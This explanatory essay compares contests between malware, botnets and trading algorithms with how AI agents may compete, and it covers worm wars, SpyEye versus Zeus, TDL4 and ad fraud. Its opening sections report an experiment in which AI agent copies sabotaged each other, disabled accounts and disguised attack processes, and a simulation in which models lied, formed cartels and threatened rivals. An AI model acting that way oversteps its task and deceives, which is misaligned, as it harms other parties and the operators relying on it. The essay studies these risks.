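# What contests between malware, bots and trading algorithms show about how AI agents may compete

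## What counts as a contest between automated programs

Automated programs run without a person at the keyboard. They are in a contest when they are under different control and either need the same limited thing or undo each other's work. For example, two pieces of malware may need the same infected machine, or two trading programs may compete for the same profit. The earliest recorded cases date from the early 1970s, and criminals, traders and, most recently, AI companies have since produced many more.

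One of the newest examples comes from an experiment in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic. Researchers started three copies of the same AI model and told each to rewrite one program in a different programming language. At first no copy had any information about the others. The copies soon began to shut down each other's work and disable each other's accounts. Anthropic called the result a "turf war". In 2016, IBTimes UK's *Mirai botnet hackers unleash cyber turf war, enslave Chinese firm's surveillance cameras* reported that Dale Drew, the security chief of the network company Level 3 Communications, had used the same phrase for a fight between criminals over household devices.

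Could someone who knew about the 2016 fight have predicted the 2026 one? Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that researchers had warned of several other recent incidents before they happened. Those warnings mostly concerned AI agents that work together, and they came from reasoning about future systems, whereas the older contests show what programs did to each other. It is easy to predict that three programs with incompatible orders will conflict on one machine, but much less obvious that they will sabotage each other without being told to. The older record is only partly relevant to that second prediction.

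The experiment is also a borderline case under the definition, because Anthropic's staff started all three copies and so in one sense controlled them all. But each copy had its own instructions, as if three employers had hired them separately, and none could carry out its instructions unless the others failed. Programs can work in the same place without being in conflict like this. A developer at Anthropic has described setting many copies of its model Claude to work on the same body of code, where each copy claimed a task by writing a small text file before it started. If two copies claimed the same task, the software that stored the code forced the later one to choose another. These copies had no reason to compete, because their goals were compatible and they had a rule for dividing the work.

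### The programs and the people who run them

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without a user's help. The engineering association IEEE contrasts it with a virus, which has to attach itself to an existing program or file to travel. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* cites a doubling time of nine minutes for the Blaster worm, fast enough for one infected machine to become about a hundred within an hour.

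An operator is the person or firm that runs a program and can change its instructions. Operators include trading firms and companies that give an AI system a task, as well as people who run malware. A botnet is a group of infected machines that one operator controls. Mirai, the malware behind the 2016 turf war, spread like a worm and built botnets out of security cameras, video recorders and home routers. At its peak in November 2016, it was running on about 600,000 devices. Its operators used them to flood websites and internet companies with traffic until their services failed.

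Researchers study such malware with honeypots, decoy machines set up for attackers to find. Antonakakis and colleagues ran honeypots that imitated badly protected household devices and saved a copy of every program that attackers tried to install.

In finance, a trading algorithm is a program that decides when and at what price to buy or sell, and sends the orders itself. A simple one might buy 100 shares whenever the price drops below $20. The industry uses the term more loosely, and FIA's *EPTA Electronic trading glossary* also counts software that works out the orders but leaves a human to place them. The orders go to an order book, the exchange's list of waiting buy and sell offers. If the lowest offer to sell is at $20.01, an order to buy at $20.01 trades at once, while an order to buy at $20.00 joins the list and waits for a seller.

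Arbitrage is profit from buying something at one price and selling it at a higher one elsewhere at almost the same moment. A program that buys a share at $20.01 on one exchange and sells it at $20.04 on another earns three cents before fees. The CFTC's *Futures Glossary*, a guide to trading terms from the US futures regulator, notes that a theoretically efficient market would offer no such opportunities. Real markets do offer them, but they usually last only until the first program trades on them.

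A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to choose actions and carry them out with tools over many steps. Shwartz, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2026) gave such agents email accounts, file storage, a memory that lasted between conversations and the ability to run commands on a computer. Twenty AI researchers then interacted with the agents for two weeks, sometimes trying to make them misbehave.

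### Displacement, races and feedback loops

Contests take three main forms, and they differ in what the programs compete for and in what happens to the loser.

In displacement, one program removes another from a machine or locks it out. The programs compete for the machine itself, along with its processor time and network connection. Once Mirai had taken over a device, for example, it stopped the programs that let others log in remotely, and it searched for rival malware and shut it down. Trend Micro's *Worm War*, a security company's study of these botnets, explains that the most powerful botnet is the one with the most routers, so every device that a rival holds is a loss. Restarting a device wiped Mirai from it but left it as vulnerable as before, so the next program to find it could take it over.

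In a race, the first program to act takes the whole prize. The standard example is arbitrage, in which programs compete for a single trade. Once one program has bought the shares at $20.01, a program that arrives a thousandth of a second later finds nothing to buy. The loser is undamaged and can try again at the next opportunity, so being faster than rivals matters more than attacking them. Trading firms therefore pay to place their servers close to the exchange's computers, a practice common enough that the CFTC has an entry for it.

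A feedback loop is a chain in which each program reacts to the other's last action, so that a small change grows. The contested resource can be hard to see here because the programs need not be targeting each other. Suppose an order book has four waiting offers to buy 100 shares each, at $50, $49, $48 and $47. Two programs each hold 100 shares and have a standing instruction to limit losses. One will sell if the best offer falls to $49, the other if it falls to $48. An outsider sells 100 shares and uses up the $50 offer. The best offer is now $49, so the first program sells and uses up that offer. This lowers the best offer to $48, and the second program sells too. The outsider's sale alone would have lowered the best offer by one dollar, but the programs' reactions bring the total fall to three. The sellers competed for a small supply of buyers, and each sale left fewer of them. The CFTC's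 glossary describes such cascades of loss-limiting orders and warns that they can lead to very large price moves where an exchange has no mechanism to interrupt them.

The forms can combine. In Anthropic's experiment, the copies created a feedback loop by answering each act of sabotage with a stronger one. In many runs, the loop ended in displacement, with one copy locking the others out.

### Three degrees of autonomy

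The programs in these contests also differ in how much they decide for themselves. The least autonomous follow fixed rules. They may react to their surroundings, but the same input always leads to the same kind of response, which a person wrote in advance. Mirai, for example, tried usernames and passwords from a built-in list of 62 pairs and could not try any others, regardless of what it found on a device.

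A program at the middle degree adjusts to what it observes. An online shop's pricing program might try several prices, record the profit from each, and use the more profitable ones more often. Its programmer chose the goal and the range of possible actions, but not the price the program settles on. If a competitor runs a similar program, each program adjusts to the other, and the programmers may be unable to predict where prices will end up.

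At the highest degree, a program chooses its own means to a goal. A language-model agent told to rewrite some code can read files, write new programs, change other users' permissions or send a message asking for help, even though no one listed these options for it beforehand. The degrees overlap, since a language-model agent may work under strict rules and a trading algorithm may combine fixed limits with learned estimates.

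Fixed-rule programs changed during their contests because people rewrote them. After Mirai's source code became public, its new operators produced dozens of variants over several months, with added targets and better ways to avoid detection. Anthropic's agents, by contrast, went through several rounds of attack and defence within four-hour runs, with no programmer involved.

### Hostility that someone wrote and hostility that nobody wrote

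Mirai hid on an infected device by giving its running process a random name. In one of Anthropic's runs, a copy of the model Opus 4.8 planned a similar disguise. It would put a random element in the name of a program that attacked its rivals' processes, so that the rivals could not find and stop the program by name. A programmer wrote Mirai's instruction to hide, but the agent came up with its disguise itself, when its instructions were about translating from one programming language to another.

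Mirai's attacks on rival malware show that its author thought removing rivals was worthwhile, and therefore that doing so is useful when several operators want the same weakly protected devices. The attacks don't show what a program would do without such an instruction, since Mirai would not have attacked its rivals without that code. But if removing rivals was useful enough for people to write it into their programs, an AI agent that searches for ways to reach its goal may find the same solution. That inference is reasonable, but only an experiment with agents that choose their own means can confirm it.

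The agent's disguise could still have a human cause even though nobody wrote it. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which probably includes many descriptions of malware, so the disguise may come from tricks like Mirai's. Later stages of training also affect how models behave. Anderson discusses a simulated business competition in which Anthropic's Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic blamed training on business tasks and training meant to make the models resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left this training out for Opus 4.8. An operator who knows only the agent's instructions may be unable to predict such a tendency.

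Feedback loops between trading algorithms fit neither description. Nobody designed the two selling programs in the example above to be hostile, and neither became hostile. The damage came from two harmless rules interacting in one market. Such cases are weak evidence about whether AI agents will become hostile to each other, but they show that a group of programs can cause harm that people would miss if they inspected each program alone.

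### Where the evidence comes from

Leaked source code gives the most exact account of what a program was built to do. Mirai's author published its code on a hacker forum in September 2016, which let anyone see which rivals it attacked. The code also included a detail that made Mirai's traffic identifiable. Each message it sent in search of new victims carried a number that would normally be random but in Mirai's messages equalled the target's address. Antonakakis and colleagues used this to pick out Mirai's traffic among everything that reached 4.7 million unused internet addresses. However, source code cannot show what happened after release. The same study found that the devices on Mirai's password list did not match the mix of devices it infected. Similarly, the code for removing rivals does not show how often Mirai found one to remove.

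Honeypots are decoy computers that record real attacks. Antonakakis and colleagues ran their own, which logged 80,000 connection attempts in about four months and collected 151 different programs, 141 of them versions of Mirai. Greene (2021), in *Honeypot (computing)*, notes that a decoy gives a narrow view of the wider network and that attackers may recognise it. Mirai also skipped a built-in list of some 340 million addresses, so a decoy at one of those would not have recorded it.

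Counting and identifying the participants is even harder. Mirai never held more than about 600,000 devices at once, but over seven months its search messages came from 55.4 million addresses, largely because internet providers keep giving devices new addresses. The researchers sorted the servers controlling the botnets into 33 groups with no shared infrastructure, which suggests many competing operators, but they could not conclusively tie each group to a different operator. An apparent fight between two botnets may occasionally be one criminal replacing an old version with a new one.

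For trading, the best source is an exchange's message record, which holds every order, change and cancellation the exchange received, with the time of each. It includes orders that came too late. Public price data leave those out, so a race with ten participants looks like one ordinary trade. But a message record covers only one exchange, while arbitrage usually involves two. It may identify the sender, but not the rule that made the program send the order. Exchanges also keep these records confidential, so outsiders need permission to see them.

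Public blockchains, the shared ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run, are open to everyone and permanently record what competing trading bots buy and sell and what they pay to have their transactions processed first. They omit attempts that never make it into a block and any private deals between a bot's operator and the people who decide the order of transactions. They also list accounts instead of owners, so two bots that seem to be rivals may belong to the same person.

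Laboratory logs come closest to showing why a program acted as it did. They can hold every command that an agent ran and the reasoning it wrote down, although that reasoning may be an incomplete guide to what produced the behaviour. Experimenters can also repeat the test. Anthropic ran its three-way conflict 120 times for each model, so the results show how often a fight ended in a lockout or a truce. Laboratory tests are artificial, however. Anthropic's researchers created the conflict on purpose and used identical copies of one model. They expect more varied behaviour from agents in ordinary use, which will have different histories and developers. The agents that Shwartz and colleagues studied worked in a more open setting, among real people with purposes of their own. But that study was exploratory and designed to find failures, so it can establish that a failure is possible but not how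 common it is.

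## Worms written to remove other worms, 1971 to 2004

The oldest case was an experiment. In 1971, Bob Thomas of the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman wrote Creeper, a program that moved from computer to computer on the ARPANET, the network that preceded the internet. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) reports that Creeper would start to print a file, stop, find another computer with the same operating system, transfer itself there and continue running. Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson then made a version that sometimes copied itself instead of only moving. He also wrote Reaper, which travelled the network looking for copies of Creeper and logged them out.

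Tomlinson said in OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*, conducted in 2014, that Creeper demonstrated that a job could move to a less busy computer. He wrote Reaper because a bug might make a self-copying program spread forever, though he also said that he wrote it purely for the satisfaction. Creeper could have reached at most 28 machines, and their operators had agreed to install the software that carried both programs. Reaper could therefore keep a list of the machines and visit them all.

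Reaper's removal of Creeper was closer to cleaning up than to fighting. Tomlinson wrote both Reaper and the version of Creeper that copied itself, and nobody lost anything when Creeper stopped. The worm-removing worms of the 2000s attacked other people's worms, on machines whose owners had not agreed to run either one.

### The worms aimed at Code Red

Chen's *Trends in Viruses and Worms* reports that on 19 July 2001 the worm Code Red infected more than 359,000 web servers within 14 hours, using a flaw in Microsoft's server software. In August a more dangerous worm, Code Red II, used the same flaw and left a back door, a hidden way in that let anyone with a web browser run commands on the server. Some people used the back door against the worm by sending infected servers commands that switched off the vulnerable software and restarted the machine.

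Others wrote worms to remove existing ones. ZDNet's *Automatic patching* (2001) reported that the code for one, Code Green, appeared on a security mailing list on 1 September. Its author, writing as Herbert HexXer, left readers to assemble and run it, and disclaimed responsibility for any damage. *White worms don't work* (Weaver and Ellis, 2006) lists it among the worms that were written but not released.

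Markus Kern also published the code of a worm called CRclean, but deliberately broke it first. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes how it would have worked. CRclean would have waited on a machine until Code Red II tried to break in, which would have shown that the sender was infected. It would then have attacked the sender, removed Code Red II and installed itself there. Because it did not search for targets, it would have avoided the flood of search traffic that most worms produce, and it would have stopped spreading once no infected machines remained. Nobody released it, so its effects are unknown.

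Code Blue did get out, in early September 2001. It entered through a different flaw in the same server software. According to Kaspersky's *Blue Code* (2001), it shut down the server program, which removed Code Red because Code Red existed only in the server's memory. It then changed the server's settings to block the type of request that Code Red used to get in.

Code Blue also used the servers it infected to attack a Chinese security company, flooding its website with traffic for an hour each day. According to an alert by the security firm ISS, republished in AusCERT's *Code Blue Worm* (2001), the worm deleted no system files and installed no back door, but it made infected servers much slower. It probably did not spread widely. Bekker's *Microsoft Points to Old Patch for Code Blue Protection* (2001) reports that Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw a year earlier and saw no sign of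 a wide outbreak.

### Welchia and Blaster

The first large contest of this kind came in August 2003. Blaster, also called Lovesan, infected about 400,000 Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had announced in July. Welchia, also called Nachi, appeared on 18 August, six days after Blaster.

Kaspersky's *Welchia* (2003) describes how the worm removed Blaster. Welchia entered computers through the flaw Blaster used or through one in Microsoft's web server software. It then looked for Blaster's running process, stopped it and deleted Blaster's file. Next, it checked for Microsoft's patch for the flaw Blaster used and, if the patch was missing, downloaded it, installed it and restarted the computer. Like some other worms of the time, Welchia was also set to expire. The email worm Sobig.F, for example, had a built-in stopping date of 10 September 2003.

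Kaspersky expected Welchia to reduce the number of Blaster infections within about a week. But Welchia looked for new victims by first sending each address a ping, a short message used to check whether a machine is there, and it sent so many so quickly that they clogged the networks of large organisations. Vincent Weafer of the security company Symantec said in *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* (Naraine, 2003) that some companies could not reach critical parts of their own networks. The traffic also prevented staff from cleaning up after Blaster. Installing the Blaster patch did not keep Welchia out, because the worm had a second way in.

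Chen lists Air Canada's check-in system and US Navy and Marine Corps computers among the systems affected. Weaver and Ellis blame Welchia, not Blaster, for disrupting the Navy and Marine Corps network, because Blaster searched slowly and its traffic looked ordinary. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* gave a different explanation, that too many computers on one network downloaded the patch at once. Welchia's pings and the downloads could both have contributed, but the pings explain why Welchia also caused trouble inside networks that already had the patch.

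Welchia reached the US State Department on 23 September 2003. According to CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System*, the department's system for checking visa applicants held more than 12.8 million records and had no backup immediately available. Enterprise Systems Journal's *State Department Blames Welchia Virus for Shutdown* (2003) reported that the United States could not issue visas anywhere in the world for nine hours.

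The State Department itself shut down its unclassified network for nine hours to protect it and remove Welchia, according to a CNN report that Richard M. Smith forwarded to a security mailing list. In InternetNews' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers*, a spokesperson said that the worm slowed communications "to a crawl" but left the visa system undamaged. The length of the outage therefore partly reflects the department's caution. Still, Welchia did what it was programmed to do, and on some networks it did more harm than the worm it removed.

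Whether Welchia's author meant well is unclear. Chen calls the worm "apparently well-intended". Weaver and Ellis note that it opened a back door on infected machines, and argue that its author used the patch to stop double infections and deleted Blaster because Blaster made computers unstable. If so, both steps helped Welchia's author keep control of the machine. A criminal and a volunteer could both have had good reason to write the same removal routine, so the routine alone does not show the author's intent. The back door is better evidence, because cleaning a computer does not require one.

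A variant called Welchia.B removed MyDoom.A, the original version of another widespread worm, and downloaded Microsoft patches. Virus Bulletin's *More core wars* (2004) reported that it appeared on 12 February 2004, the day MyDoom.A was programmed to stop spreading. The analysts Peter Ferrie, Péter Ször and Frédéric Perriot proposed calling such a program a "jealous worm" rather than a "good worm".

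### Netsky, Bagle and MyDoom

Two weeks later, several worm authors were responding to each other directly. Netsky, Bagle and MyDoom were commonly called worms, but they were not worms in the strict sense because they spread by email and mostly relied on people to open an attachment. They collected email addresses from each infected PC and sent themselves to those addresses. Some also installed back doors.

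New versions of Netsky removed Bagle and MyDoom from the PCs they infected. MyDoom's writers responded with MyDoom.G, which Netsky could not disable. The Register's *War of the worms turns into war of words* counted nine new versions of Bagle and three of Netsky in roughly a week from 27 February 2004. According to Enterprise Systems Journal's *Worm Writers One-Up Each Other*, Kaspersky found five new versions of the three worms within three hours in early March.

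The authors also hid insults in their code. Netsky.F contained the line "You are a looser!!!!", and a version of Bagle contained "don't ruine our bussiness, wanna start a war ?" If the Bagle line was sincere, its author was making money from infected PCs and saw Netsky as a threat to that income. Enterprise Systems Journal offered a similar explanation for Netsky, that its authors did not want to share the harvested addresses.

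Steven Sundermeier of the antivirus company Central Command thought the quarrel looked like a war over power and seniority, but he warned that it might be a cover for something else, since nobody could trust what virus writers put in their code. The insults are therefore weak evidence of a real conflict. The removal routines are stronger evidence, because they took infected machines away from the other side whatever the writers' motives were.

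In May 2004, German police arrested an 18-year-old, Sven Jaschan, who confessed to writing Netsky. The copies of Netsky already on people's PCs would go on deleting Bagle and MyDoom wherever their instructions matched, but they could not adapt to new versions of either worm, and the person who had been adapting them was in custody. The programs carried out the individual attacks on each other, but the escalation depended on people who read a rival's latest version and wrote a response to it.

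### A model of one worm replacing another

How quickly can one worm displace another? Toyoizumi and Kara (2002), in *Predators*, adapted the equations that biologists use for predators and prey. In their model, x is the number of machines with a virus and y is the number of predators, programs that spread as the virus does but remove it:

dx/dt = rx − axy

dy/dt = bxy

Each copy of the virus produces r new copies per hour. If there are x copies of the virus and y predators, the predators remove axy copies per hour, because the number of encounters depends on both x and y. The predators multiply at a rate of bxy, so they stop multiplying when the virus is gone. Unlike in nature, someone designs these predators and can choose b by deciding how many copies a predator makes after each removal.

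The virus keeps growing until the number of predators reaches r/a. In the paper's main example, r is 2, a and b are both 0.01, and the outbreak starts with 100 infected machines and one predator. By the paper's formula, the virus peaks at about 960 infected machines, when there are 200 predators, and dies out when there are about 1,570.

The predators also use up network capacity, so Toyoizumi and Kara looked for the value of b that minimizes the peak combined number of viruses and predators. The best value in this example is about 0.0086, which gives a peak of about 1,560. With a value one fifth as large, the virus spreads out of control and the peak is about 5,300. With a value five times as large, the virus disappears sooner but the predators reach about 1,950.

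Toyoizumi and Kara concluded that a predator could have held Code Red and its predators to about 2,000 copies worldwide, compared with the 359,000 machines that Code Red infected. That is far too optimistic, because they assumed the rate at which a predator finds any particular infected machine instead of measuring it. Their paper reproduces a curve that the security researcher Stuart Staniford fitted to Code Red's spread, with a growth rate of 1.8 per hour among 510,000 machines. Each copy of Code Red therefore found any particular machine at a rate of 1.8/510,000, or about 3.5 in a million per hour. For the predator, they assumed one in a hundred per hour, which is nearly 3,000 times as fast. The paper suggests that a predator could watch for the virus's own traffic, which might help to find it, but gives no evidence for an advantage of that size.

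The model is more useful for a simpler case. Suppose 100,000 machines all hold worm A, and worm B arrives on 10 of them. B spreads by replacing A, and at first it doubles every hour. No machines are free, so every machine that B gains is one that A loses. If y machines hold B, then 100,000 − y hold A, and the predator equation becomes:

dy/dt = by(100,000 − y)

The solution is an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve:

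y(t) = 100,000 / (1 + 9,999e^(−0.693t))

At the start, 9,999 machines hold A for each one that holds B. The growth rate of something that doubles every hour is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. B holds half of the machines when 9,999e^(−0.693t) equals 1, after ln(9,999)/0.693, or about 13.3 hours. After ten hours B has about 9% of the machines, so most of the takeover happens in the last few hours.

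| Machines with B at the start | Initial doubling time | Time to hold half | Time to hold 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 hour | 13.3 hours | 19.9 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 hour | 6.6 hours | 13.3 hours |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 6.6 hours | 10.0 hours |
| 10 | 2 hours | 26.6 hours | 39.8 hours |

Doubling a worm's speed shortens the time it takes to reach the halfway point about as much as launching it from a hundred times as many machines, so its author has more reason to improve its speed than to prepare a larger launch.

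The calculation assumes that A never resists. If A could take machines back at the same rate, the gains and losses would cancel, and B would stay at about 10 machines. If A closed the flaw it had used to get in, and B had no other way in, B would never spread. The model also leaves out people who install patches or switch machines off, and network congestion, which Welchia showed to be serious. *Model-Based Analysis of Two Fighting Worms* (Tamimi, 2004) added patches and antivirus software to the predator-prey approach.

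### The dispute over helpful worms

Supporters of helpful worms, or "white worms", point out that many people do not install patches. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that Blaster used about a month before Welchia appeared. Toyoizumi and Kara add that antivirus update servers can be overloaded in an outbreak, or attacked. A worm needs no central server and can reach a neglected machine without waiting for its owner to act. A helpful worm that multiplies only after it finds a virus should also cause less traffic than one that copies itself everywhere.

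Weaver and Ellis reject white worms without exception. One of their arguments is that a white worm released in response to an outbreak would arrive too late. They simulated a malicious worm spreading among 300,000 vulnerable machines, and released an equally fast white worm once the malicious one had infected a certain share of them. When that share was 0.1% or more, the white worm made almost no difference. Even at 0.01%, it protected less than 3% of the machines in the median of 100 runs, because the malicious worm, though on only 30 machines, had already doubled almost five times. If both worms started at the same moment, the white worm would save half of the machines on average. A list of targets prepared in advance would make the white worm faster, but the attacker could use one too.

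In the example above, worm B starts with 10 machines against 100,000 and still wins because it can replace worm A. The simulation results differ because the white worm protects only the machines it reaches first. Which outcome is more likely therefore depends largely on whether an infected machine stays open to a second worm. Weaver and Ellis argue that it often does not. Attackers routinely close the flaw they used, and some worms accidentally block a second infection because the program they break into stops responding, as happened with Blaster on Windows 2000. A white worm would then need a flaw that the first worm's author did not know about or had left open. Welchia shows that one worm can displace another, but Blaster's author had done little to prevent it.

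Another problem is that a white worm would have to launch automatically to stop a worm as fast as Slammer, which infected about 90% of its potential victims within ten minutes in January 2003. The best detection systems that Weaver and Ellis knew of still produced about one false alarm a day, and each false alarm could release a white worm onto the internet.

Even a worm meant to be harmless is hard to control. In their experiments at Xerox, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight on a few machines and found dozens crashed in the morning. They suspected that one copy had become corrupted, so that it crashed every machine it entered and the worm then searched for another. They stopped every copy with a message they had built in for that purpose, but by then about 100 machines were down. This happened inside one organisation, even though Shoch and Hupp had designed the worm not to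 touch the machines' disks.

The legal objection applies even to a worm that works perfectly. Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in most countries, whatever the intention, and Weaver and Ellis warn that a government's worm could cross a border and provoke retaliation. They prefer patch management, in which owners install a small program that receives and applies updates. It reaches only machines whose owners agreed to it, and it can work faster than a worm because it does not have to search for them. Anyone with permission to change a machine can use this method instead of a worm. The machines' operators had agreed to Reaper, but even Tomlinson doubted that a modern version would be practical.

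This answer works well for companies but less well for neglected home computers, whose owners are the least likely to install an update tool. Weaver and Ellis recommend their alternative for networks that someone controls, so it leaves part of the supporters' problem unsolved. As they acknowledge, patch management also cannot reliably recover a machine that a worm has already taken over, because malware often disables such tools. Insecure home devices later raised the same problem, and Hajime and BrickerBot entered them without permission. A worm is still not a good solution. Welchia reached many computers that their owners had failed to patch, but its traffic also burdened some people who had already patched theirs.

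## Criminal botnets, rival removal and advertising fraud, 2006 to 2018

In 2004, Bagle's author complained in the worm's code that Netsky was ruining a business. Over the next decade such businesses grew, and their operators used infected computers to steal bank passwords, send spam, sell anonymous internet access and load advertisements that nobody saw. Removing other malware could now add to an operator's income, and several criminal programs included a routine to do it.

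### What sole possession is worth

A stolen bank password loses most of its value once another criminal has used it to empty the account. In February 2010, ITBusiness.ca reported that a new password-stealing program, SpyEye, could remove its better-known competitor Zeus from an infected PC, which would give SpyEye exclusive access to the usernames and passwords there. Programs that do the same job can also break each other. SpyEye and Zeus altered the same parts of a web browser to copy what people typed into forms, and Malware Intelligence's *SpyEye Bot (Part two)* (2010) gives this overlap as the motive for removing Zeus. An infected PC also has limited processor time and bandwidth, though a shortage matters more to an operator sending spam than to one waiting for a password.

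A second program also makes the computer's owner more likely to notice something wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that an infected machine earns its operator 10 cents a day, and that the owner has a 1% chance each day of finding and removing the malware. The infection then lasts 100 days on average and earns $10. If a noisy second program raises the daily chance to 3%, the infection lasts about 33 days on average and earns $3.33. Removing the second program is therefore worth $6.67, even if that program steals nothing. The removal routine has to be written only once, and every copy of the malware can then use it at almost no cost.

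But suppose another criminal offers the operator 20 cents to install a program on the same machine. If the program raises the daily chance of discovery from 1% to 1.01%, it costs the operator about 10 cents in lost earnings, so the offer is worth taking. If it raises the chance to 1.1%, it costs 91 cents. Sharing makes sense when the other program is unlikely to be noticed, doesn't need the same resources and brings in a payment. The 20-cent price is realistic for the time. According to Kaspersky's *TDL4*, the operators of a large botnet were paying other criminals 2 to 20 cents for each computer on which they installed its malware in 2011.

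### SpyEye and Zeus

Zeus and SpyEye were kits that criminals bought to build and run their own botnets. Zeus was the established product when SpyEye appeared on Russian-language forums around the start of 2010. SpyEye's main author, who used the names Gribodemon and Harderman, told Malware Intelligence that the kit cost about $500. US prosecutors later identified him as Aleksandr Panin.

Buyers of SpyEye could turn on an option called "Kill Zeus" when they built their version of the program. IOActive's *Reversal and Analysis of the Zeus and SpyEye Banking Trojans* (2018) lists it as a configuration setting, alongside the addresses of the buyer's servers. Panin told Malware Intelligence that SpyEye sent the running copy of Zeus a command to remove itself, then deleted Zeus's program file. The method therefore relied on a command built into Zeus, which Zeus's author could change. Symantec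 warned that Zeus 2.0 would be hard to remove, both for users and for programs that advertised a "Kill Zeus" feature.

Version 2.0 also let several copies of Zeus run on one PC, each sending the victim's data to a different operator. Zeus's author sold to many criminals, so this may have suited him better than having his customers' botnets evict each other. SpyEye's buyers did not always need to remove Zeus either. Infopackets' *New Spy Eye 'Toolkit' Kills Trojan, Then Steals Bank Info* reported that SpyEye could also copy the data Zeus stole as Zeus sent it to its operator.

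Analyses of SpyEye's code show how its option to remove Zeus worked, but they include no count of the copies removed. When Symantec first described the option, researchers had not yet tested it, according to Softpedia's *New Crimeware Toolkit Threatens Zeus*. Finextra's *Mother of all mergers* reports that SpyEye's promotional material emphasized the option, and cites data from the security company RSA showing one new SpyEye server for every two new Zeus servers. SpyEye was cheaper than Zeus, which could explain its growth, so the growth is not evidence that it was removing Zeus from individual PCs.

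The rivalry ended with an agreement. KrebsOnSecurity's *SpyEye v. ZeuS Rivalry Ends in Quiet Merger* (2010) reproduced an 11 October 2010 forum message in which Panin announced he would take over support for Zeus. He wrote that he had received its source code for free, so that existing customers would keep technical support. Zeus's author, known as Slavik, had stopped supporting it. The US Justice Department later alleged that Slavik was Evgeniy Bogachev and that Panin also received the right to sell Zeus.

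The two programs did not fully merge. Dark Reading's *Zeus-SpyEye Merger Advances* reported that Trend Micro had found some Zeus code in an unfinished version of SpyEye, but the mix was far from even. According to Softpedia's *ZeuS and SpyEye Never Actually Merged*, each program had once contained code to remove the other, but the later SpyEye no longer treated Zeus as a competitor. A seller who supported both products had little reason to let one delete the other. Older copies of SpyEye with the removal option turned on could have kept removing Zeus, since the agreement did not change their code.

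### TDL4 and Kovter

TDL4, the botnet whose operators paid up to 20 cents per infection, infected about 4.5 million computers in the first three months of 2011. It removed some malware and installed other malware. Kaspersky found code in TDL4 for deleting about 20 malicious programs, including Zeus. TDL4 recognised these programs by their file names and by traces in the computer's settings. It also stopped the computer from contacting the servers of other botnets, so a rival program that survived deletion would have been unable to receive orders or deliver stolen data.

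Over roughly the same months, TDL4 installed nearly 30 other malicious programs, including one for sending spam. Kaspersky explained that the removals reduced competition, prevented programs from interfering with each other and kept the user from noticing an infection. Avoiding notice cannot have been the overriding aim, because TDL4 also installed fake antivirus programs, which make money by alarming the user. Its operators presumably accepted the risk of being noticed in return for payment. They could also end the arrangement, because TDL4 could delete the programs it had installed.

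Kaspersky found signs that once TDL4 was ready, its operators sold the previous version, TDL-3, to the makers of another malicious program. Kaspersky suggests they thought TDL4 was far enough ahead that the buyers would pose little threat.

Kovter used a gentler method to keep rivals out. It began as ransomware, which locks a computer and demands payment, but Proofpoint's *Threat Actor Profile* reports that its developers had converted it to advertising fraud by the end of March 2014. Ransomware has to reveal itself to collect money, whereas a program that loads advertisements in the background earns money only until someone removes it. Its operator therefore has more to lose if other malware on the same computer attracts attention.

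On 29 June 2015, the security researcher Kafeine noticed that several of his test machines were downloading the latest version of Flash Player, a program for showing video and animation. The ad fraud trojan Kovter had started the downloads. Adobe had published the update six days earlier to fix a serious flaw, and criminals were already adding attacks on that flaw to exploit kits, which infect people's computers when they visit a web page. SecurityWeek's *Ad Fraud Trojan Kovter Patches Flash Player, IE* reports that Kovter also updated Internet Explorer and fetched both updates from the manufacturers' own sites.

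Kafeine thought the goal was "most probably to close the door" to further infections, according to Security Affairs' *Kovter trojan patches Flash Player, IE to close the door*. The browser update fits this explanation because it fixed two flaws that exploit kits often used. Kovter itself had entered some computers through Internet Explorer. But nobody outside the operation could see how many infections the updates prevented.

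Kovter also took distribution from another advertising-fraud program, Miuref, without attacking it. In December 2014, Proofpoint found that a group of hacked websites had switched from infecting visitors with Miuref to infecting them with Kovter. Kovter's developers had just begun to let other criminals distribute it, so the criminals who controlled those websites may have taken a better offer.

### How advertising fraud works

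Websites sell much of their advertising space through automated auctions. When someone opens a page, the website's owner, called the publisher, offers the space through one trading platform, and advertisers bid for it through another. The auction finishes before the page has loaded. The winner's advertisement then appears, and the winner pays the publisher through intermediaries. *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018), a joint investigation by Google and the fraud-detection company White Ops, notes that billions of these auctions take place every day. Nobody can check each one by hand, so advertisers depend on automated reports about the page and its visitor.

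A fraudster can fake both the page and the visitor. To fake the page, the fraudster builds a nearly empty one and offers its ad space under the name of a well-known newspaper. To fake the visitor, the fraudster runs a program that opens the page in a browser, moves the mouse and plays the video. If an advertiser pays $10 per thousand views, a million fake views would bring in $10,000 before intermediaries take their share. In practice a fraudster earns less, because many offers find no buyer and filters reject others.

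Some filters block traffic from internet addresses with a history of fraud, or from data centres, which few real readers use to browse the web. Others run code on the page to test whether the visitor behaves like a person. Publishers can also post a file, called ads.txt, that names the companies allowed to sell their ad space. Buyers can check this file and reject offers from anyone else.

### Methbot and 3ve

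Methbot ran from September 2014 to December 2016. Its operator, Aleksandr Zhukov, had a company that was paid to place advertisements on websites. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*, he used more than 2,000 rented servers to load the advertisements on blank pages and claimed the pages belonged to more than 6,000 real publishers. He also leased more than 765,000 internet addresses and registered them in the names of American internet providers, so that the servers looked like home computers. The programs on the servers clicked at random, stopped videos midway and appeared to be logged in to Facebook. Because Zhukov rented the servers, he did not need to remove anyone else's malware from them.

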